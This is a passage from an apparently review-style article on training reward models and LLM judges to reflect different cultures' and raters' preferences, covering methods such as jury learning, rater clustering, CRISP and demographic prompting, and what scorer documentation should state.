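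Oh and colleagues also looked only at pairs on which local participants and the general model disagreed. The best OpenAssistant version sided with the local participants on just 29% of them. The researchers do not want this figure to be too high, because a high figure could mean that the model has learned extreme or careless choices. But unless most of those disagreements were noise, a reward model for Chile that sides against Chileans about 70% of the time in such cases has learned little about what Chileans prefer. Giving strong disagreements less weight protects against noise, but it also reduces the influence of the largest cultural differences.

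An option that needs fewer resources is to train one model and specify in its input whose preference to predict. *ComPO* (2024) reports that reward models predicted Reddit users' preferences more accurately when the input named the community. A single model can learn the preferences that communities have in common from their combined data, but it still needs preference data from each community.

### Models that predict each rater

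Another approach keeps each rater's judgments separate until the end. The most direct way is to train a model for each rater, which takes a lot of compute. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) compares this with a shared model that processes the text once and has a separate output for each rater.

*Jury Learning* (2022) applies the idea to toxic comments. Its model learns a set of numbers for each comment, each annotator and each group that annotators belong to, such as women or conservatives, and combines these to predict how a given annotator would score a comment from 0 to 4. The user specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The program draws 100 such juries from the annotators in the data, averages the predicted scores within each jury and reports the median of the 100 averages.

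The training data came from 107,620 comments with five ratings each. The 17,280 annotators described their backgrounds and rated at least 20 comments each. On new comments, an ordinary model missed individual annotators' scores by 0.90 points on average. Adding information about the annotators' groups cut the error to 0.81, and also adding information about the individuals cut it to 0.61. The ordinary model was least accurate for Black annotators, and their error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

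About two-thirds of the improvement came from information about the individual rater. Some of that gain probably reflects how harshly or generously each person scores, since learning that someone always scores high improves a model's predictions for that person even if it captures nothing about their taste. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar pattern for LLMs. Training them on raters' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions, while training on each rater's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. A team adding a new country therefore needs people there to rate a few dozen responses each, because a description of the country's population is a poor substitute.

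Raters can also be grouped by how they rate. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) sorted raters into clusters, usually three, by how often each pair agreed. Their models then learned a separate output for each cluster. This method needs only anonymous rater codes and enough texts rated by several people, and it doesn't assume that people from the same country think alike.

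Compared with training on the majority label, the best variants raised the average F1 score across 40 datasets in 18 languages from 42.7 to 55.1 for sentiment, from 45.1 to 49.2 for emotion and from 61.2 to 73.9 for hate speech. Only 15 of the datasets had enough annotators to need clustering, and in the others each annotator was a cluster.

One language, isiZulu, also accounts for about 5 of the 13 points gained on hate speech. In isiZulu, the majority-label model scored 21.0, roughly what a model would get by always giving the same answer, and the rival scored 89.7. Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions into a majority vote and tested it against the human majority. Their results suggest that keeping disagreement in the training data can help predict the majority, but they don't show how well the model predicts each cluster.

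### Why more diverse raters may not be enough

Researchers who find a cultural bias often ask for more diverse raters, as Laverghetta and colleagues did for their item generator. If the team still averages the ratings, this mainly shifts the label from one group's score towards another's. In the example of eighty raters who gave a 4 and twenty who gave a 2, an even split between the two groups would move the label from 3.6 to 3.0. The new label is 0.6 closer to the second group's score and 0.6 further from the first's, and it is still a score that nobody gave.

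If a single score has to serve everyone, a better compromise can still be worth having. The average from a panel that resembles the users has the smallest squared error across them, which is a reason to match the panel to the users rather than make it as varied as possible.

If the team keeps the two group averages, 4 and 2, a scorer can learn to predict both. A later user can then see the disagreement and choose how to weight the groups without collecting new ratings.

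Scoring each group separately makes the scores less reliable. The Chinese students who rated stories for creativity had a single-rater reliability of .14. The average of thirty such raters has a reliability of .83, but if the thirty come from six groups of five, each group's average has a reliability of only .45. A team that wants group scores therefore has to recruit enough raters in every group, not just a few of each nationality for one panel.

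### Giving raters something to disagree about

A varied panel also can't express a preference that none of the available answers satisfies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every available answer is secular, religious annotators can't show their preference.

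The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they reflected traditional or secular values, or in whether they stressed economic and physical security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, so treating a country as one group can mislead. The English answers of 21 LLMs nearly all favored secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

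Asking an LLM for several answers independently mostly produced similar ones, and only 15% of sets of four included a traditional answer. Asking one LLM to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised that share to 60%. The share of sets that included an answer stressing security rose from 30% to 53%.

Community Alignment, a dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so users of the data can see where annotators disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices.

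The researchers measured the benefit in a separate experiment on PRISM's prompts. They trained LLMs to favour one kind of value at a time, then checked how often the LLMs' answers reflected that value better than the original model's answers did. Models trained with ordinary sets of answers, including PRISM's own from 21 LLMs, won little more than half the time. With the deliberately varied sets, fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

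In that experiment, GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models. Varied answers make a known preference easier to learn, but the experiment did not test whether training on Community Alignment's human choices produces a model that better predicts the choices of Brazilians or Indians.

The same problem can arise in creativity scoring. If a Nigerian panel rates only American students' uses for a brick, its ratings may look much like an American panel's because the ideas the two panels would rate differently are missing. Collecting responses from both countries is as important as recruiting raters from both.

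### CRISP: rewards from written norms

A reward model can also learn from descriptions of a culture instead of choices by its members. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,629 norms for 19 cultures from three existing datasets. GPT-5.5 turned them into everyday scenes that depend on a norm without stating it, and other GPT-5.5 agents checked and revised the scenes. In one scene, colleagues in Germany give someone a farewell gift, and the appropriate response is to open it in front of them.

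LLMs wrote answers to the scenes, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was shown the norm, scored them from 1 to 5. Two small reward models were then trained to rank the higher-scoring answers above the others. In the farewell scene, general reward models gave the higher score to a warm, polite answer that left the gift unopened, while CRISP's gave it to an answer that opened the gift.

On 222 test scenes, the larger CRISP model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16 for each question. Its picks averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for random picks and 3.83 for picks by the best general reward model, which is about 17 times larger. On another benchmark, CultureForest, CRISP's picks scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for random picks, while all seven general models did worse than random. Training a small LLM, Qwen3-4B, with CRISP's rewards raised its average on the test scenes from 3.27 to 3.69.

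GPT-5.6 Sol scored both the training answers and the test answers, which weakens this result. A reward model that had learned GPT-5.6 Sol's scoring patterns would do well on the test even if people in the 19 cultures disagreed with it. The CultureForest result is better evidence because that benchmark has its own scoring method, although some of the same researchers built it.

The human check was small, with two annotators scoring 100 answers, about five per culture. Their agreement with each other (alpha .70) was close to their agreement with GPT-5.6 Sol (.73). But the annotators, like the LLM, could see the written norm, so the check shows that people and the LLM apply a given rule in much the same way. It doesn't show that people in Iran or Mexico accept the rule or would like the answer. Two annotators could not establish that for 19 cultures, whatever their backgrounds. Yuan and colleagues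 warn that the data may simplify varied practices and that nobody should use them to stereotype individuals.

A better test would have several people from each culture rate the answers without seeing the norm. Even then, the method would suit scoring appropriateness better than scoring originality, because a creative idea may well break a convention, and a reward model trained on conventions could penalise it for that.

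### Asking a judge to take a group's view

The easiest proposed fix is to tell an LLM judge to answer as, say, a Black woman with a college degree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this on 23 open LLMs, using 43,402 human ratings of how polite, intimate or offensive a text was. It compared the distribution of a group's ratings with the distribution the LLM predicted, because two groups can have the same average rating while their members disagree in different ways.

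Without a profile, the LLMs' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. For the instruction-tuned versions that people normally use as judges, the average gap in fit between White and Black raters was equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one point.

Adding a profile tended to make this worse by moving predictions closer to majority groups' ratings and further from minority groups' ratings. This was especially true for offensiveness, where profiles with two attributes did more harm than profiles with one.

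One example looks like stereotyping. Four women rated a comment that criticised politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. A Llama model told to answer as a woman put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Four raters are too few to establish what women think, but the model's prediction was much less divided than their ratings.

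*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of up to nine demographic attributes on five small LLMs. On toxicity, the right combination improved four models' agreement with human raters. Mistral's kappa, for instance, rose from .276 to .323. On politeness, four models did best with no demographic profile, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from .349 to .252.

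They conclude that one to three attributes work best and that a full profile hurts. Part of this pattern may come from how they compared the prompts. With eight attributes there are 56 possible sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 results will usually beat a single result. The profile can also be worded in different ways. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reviews prompts from 47 papers and finds that they differ in how they assign the role and how they signal the group.

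None of these tests involved creativity, but telling judges to answer as Americans also failed to bring them into line with Lee and colleagues' American panel. A team could still try a profile if it has enough ratings from real members of the group to check the result, though it could often use those ratings to correct the scorer directly.

### Whose standard should apply?

When two reliable panels disagree, one can argue for using the standard of the test taker's own community, the standard of whoever will use the score, or a common standard for everyone.

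The test taker's community is the natural standard for judging originality in classroom feedback. Originality depends on what people nearby have already thought of, so a use for a rope that is ordinary in one country may be original in another. But two students can then get different scores for the same idea, and someone has to assign each student to a community, which is awkward for a child who grew up in two.

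A publisher or company has good reason to prefer the standard of its own readers or customers, because it wants to know how they will react. It can also check the scores against what they later buy. The argument is weaker for university admissions. A panel of university staff may reward the kind of idea that the university's current students already produce, and applicants from elsewhere have no say in the standard.

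International comparisons need a common standard, since equal answers should earn equal scores. But a standard set by averaging gives the largest groups the most influence, and one based on rules that judges in every country can apply may leave out much of what people mean by creativity, as the original PISA scoring did.

The purpose of the score will often determine which standard to use. Where it doesn't, the people who bear the consequences should help to choose the standard before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each side will know which one favours it. *Jury Learning* argues that developers should choose their jury openly and publish its composition, and warns that a platform might use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

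The practical stakes may be smaller than the argument suggests. When 16 online moderators each designed a jury, 13 aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness. Their juries reversed an ordinary classifier's decision on an average of 13.6% of comments, which tended to be those that annotators disagreed about most. A school could likewise score every response by each panel's standard and have people review only those that pass by one standard and fail by another.

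### What the documentation should state

A user can make these choices only if the developer says whose ratings the scorer was trained on. Even careful studies can leave this unclear. *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (2026) describes Ocsai as a GPT-4o-mini model trained on about 27,000 rated responses, and cites a 2023 paper. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, so a reader can't learn from that citation which ratings this version was trained on.

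Here is what a useful record might contain, for an invented scorer.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Raters | Four psychology students in Warsaw, aged 20 to 23, all native Polish speakers; reliability of their average .82; individual ratings available |
| Instructions | Originality only, from 1 to 5, with no scored examples |
| Languages | Trained on Polish; also tested on Czech |
| Items | Uses for a brick, a can and a rope; correlation .78 on these and .55 on a new object |
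| Tested populations | 400 Polish adults (average error +0.1 points) and 150 Czech students (−0.4 points) |
| Corrections | A line fitted to 200 Czech ratings, with its formula and date |
| LLM-written responses | Not tested |
| Unsupported uses | Admissions, comparisons between countries, children, judging whether an idea would work |
| Version | Exact model and date; earlier tests do not apply to later versions |

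Descriptions of unsupported uses should be specific enough for developers to recognize when they shouldn't use a scorer. Oh and colleagues warn, for example, that their reward models were trained on English data and should not be assumed to reflect preferences expressed in Spanish in Chile and Mexico or in Hebrew in Israel. A Chilean developer can tell from this warning that they should collect Spanish ratings first, which they could not tell from a general statement that "cultural differences may affect results."
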